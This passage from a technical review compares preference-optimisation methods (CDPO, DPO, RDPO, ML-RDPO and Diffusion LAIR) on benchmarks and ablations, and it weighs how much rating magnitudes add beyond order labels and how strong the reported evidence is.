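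On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more comparisons than DPO, but both models lost more than nine times out of ten. If the test used the benchmark's original 500 prompts, CDPO won roughly 30 comparisons and DPO 19, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. Arena-Hard also counts every prompt equally, so it can't show whether a model makes better trade-offs. The result does suggest that CDPO's emphasis on important pairs didn't reduce its wins overall.

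Whitfill and Slocum repeated the first three measurements with other values of $\beta$. Each cell gives DPO's score, then CDPO's.

| $\beta$ | All pairs equal | Weighted by willingness to pay | Weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0%, 65.0% | 47.2%, 75.6% | 47.7%, 65.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1%, 51.6% | 52.8%, 56.7% | 46.0%, 49.0% |
| 0.25 | 34.0%, 34.0% | 22.8%, 28.2% | 24.8%, 26.9% |

CDPO has the higher score in all six weighted comparisons. But its lead on the willingness-to-pay measure ranges from 3.9 to 28.4 points, and at $\beta = 0.25$ both methods do far worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum read the table as showing robustness, which is fair for the direction of the effect but not its size.

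Scores below 50% are odd if the measure compares the rewards that training implies, because training would then have taught the model the wrong order on most pairs. They would be less odd if the measure compares the probability the model gives each response. Longer texts have lower probabilities, so a model can favour the shorter, worse response before any preference training, and a high $\beta$ would preserve that preference. The starting model's score would help show which explanation is right.

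The choice of $\beta$ doesn't seem to have exaggerated CDPO's advantage. The training recipe that Whitfill and Slocum copied uses 0.01, where CDPO has its largest lead, and they changed it to 0.1 because they found that this improved performance. Comparing each method at its own best value would be fairer, if the developer chose those values on separate data. Repeated runs would also be practical, since one run took about five hours on a single GPU. Five runs of each method at all three values would take about 150 hours.

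### Rating gaps and ranks in other experiments

Viano and colleagues tested their methods, RDPO and ML-RDPO, which combine order and rating gaps, on a larger set of comparisons. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against GPT-4 on two sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. In the six combinations of model and benchmark, RDPO came first three times and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first twice, and RPO, an earlier method that also uses order and rating gaps, came first once.

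No method that used order alone came first, and neither did Distilled DPO, which uses ratings alone and has the same squared loss as CDPO. This is mild evidence that developers should keep the order labels even when they have magnitudes. When Viano and colleagues removed the ratings from half of the training data, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO, so developers may not need to collect magnitudes for every pair.

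A language model produced the ratings in UltraFeedback and another judged the results, so these experiments don't test magnitudes supplied by people. The error bars treat each prompt as an independent sample and leave out variation between training runs, which could change the order of methods with similar results. The gains were also more visible on models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters than on the larger ones, which is a reason to check whether they persist at greater scale. Every prompt counts equally in these win rates, so a method could do better because ratings help it ignore mislabelled pairs, even if it doesn't weigh improvements any better.

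An experiment on image generators separates order from magnitude more cleanly. Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their method, Diffusion LAIR, which learns from several scored images per prompt. They then removed information from the scores. One version kept only the ranks, spaced equally from 0 to 1. Another gave the best image a score of 1 and all the others 0. The table shows the resulting images' average scores on two automatic measures: PickScore, which also supplied the training scores, and ImageReward, which was not used in training.

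| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 21.24 | 0.165 |
| Ranks only | 21.73 | 0.579 |
| Best image only | 21.94 | 0.780 |
| Full scores | 21.99 | 0.811 |

Training on the best image alone kept 92% of the gain in PickScore and 95% of the gain in ImageReward. Wang and colleagues found that training on full scores did best on all five measures, but the extra benefit was small, and they give no error ranges for it.

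Training on ranks did worse than marking only the best image, although ranks contain more information. Equal spacing still assumes something about magnitude, namely that the gap between first and second place is the same as the gap between fourth and fifth. If one image is far better than the rest, that assumption is wrong, and marking only the winner is more accurate. The replacement also changes the size of the training weights, which may explain some of the difference.

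This ablation concerns gaps between images for the same prompt, but a developer choosing between the ibuprofen correction and the spelling fix needs to know about gaps across prompts. A similar experiment could isolate those by training a second model on scores rescaled so that every prompt has the same spread, which preserves the relative gaps within each prompt. If the second model had a lower weighted accuracy than the first at the same distance from the reference model, losing the magnitudes across prompts would be responsible for the drop.
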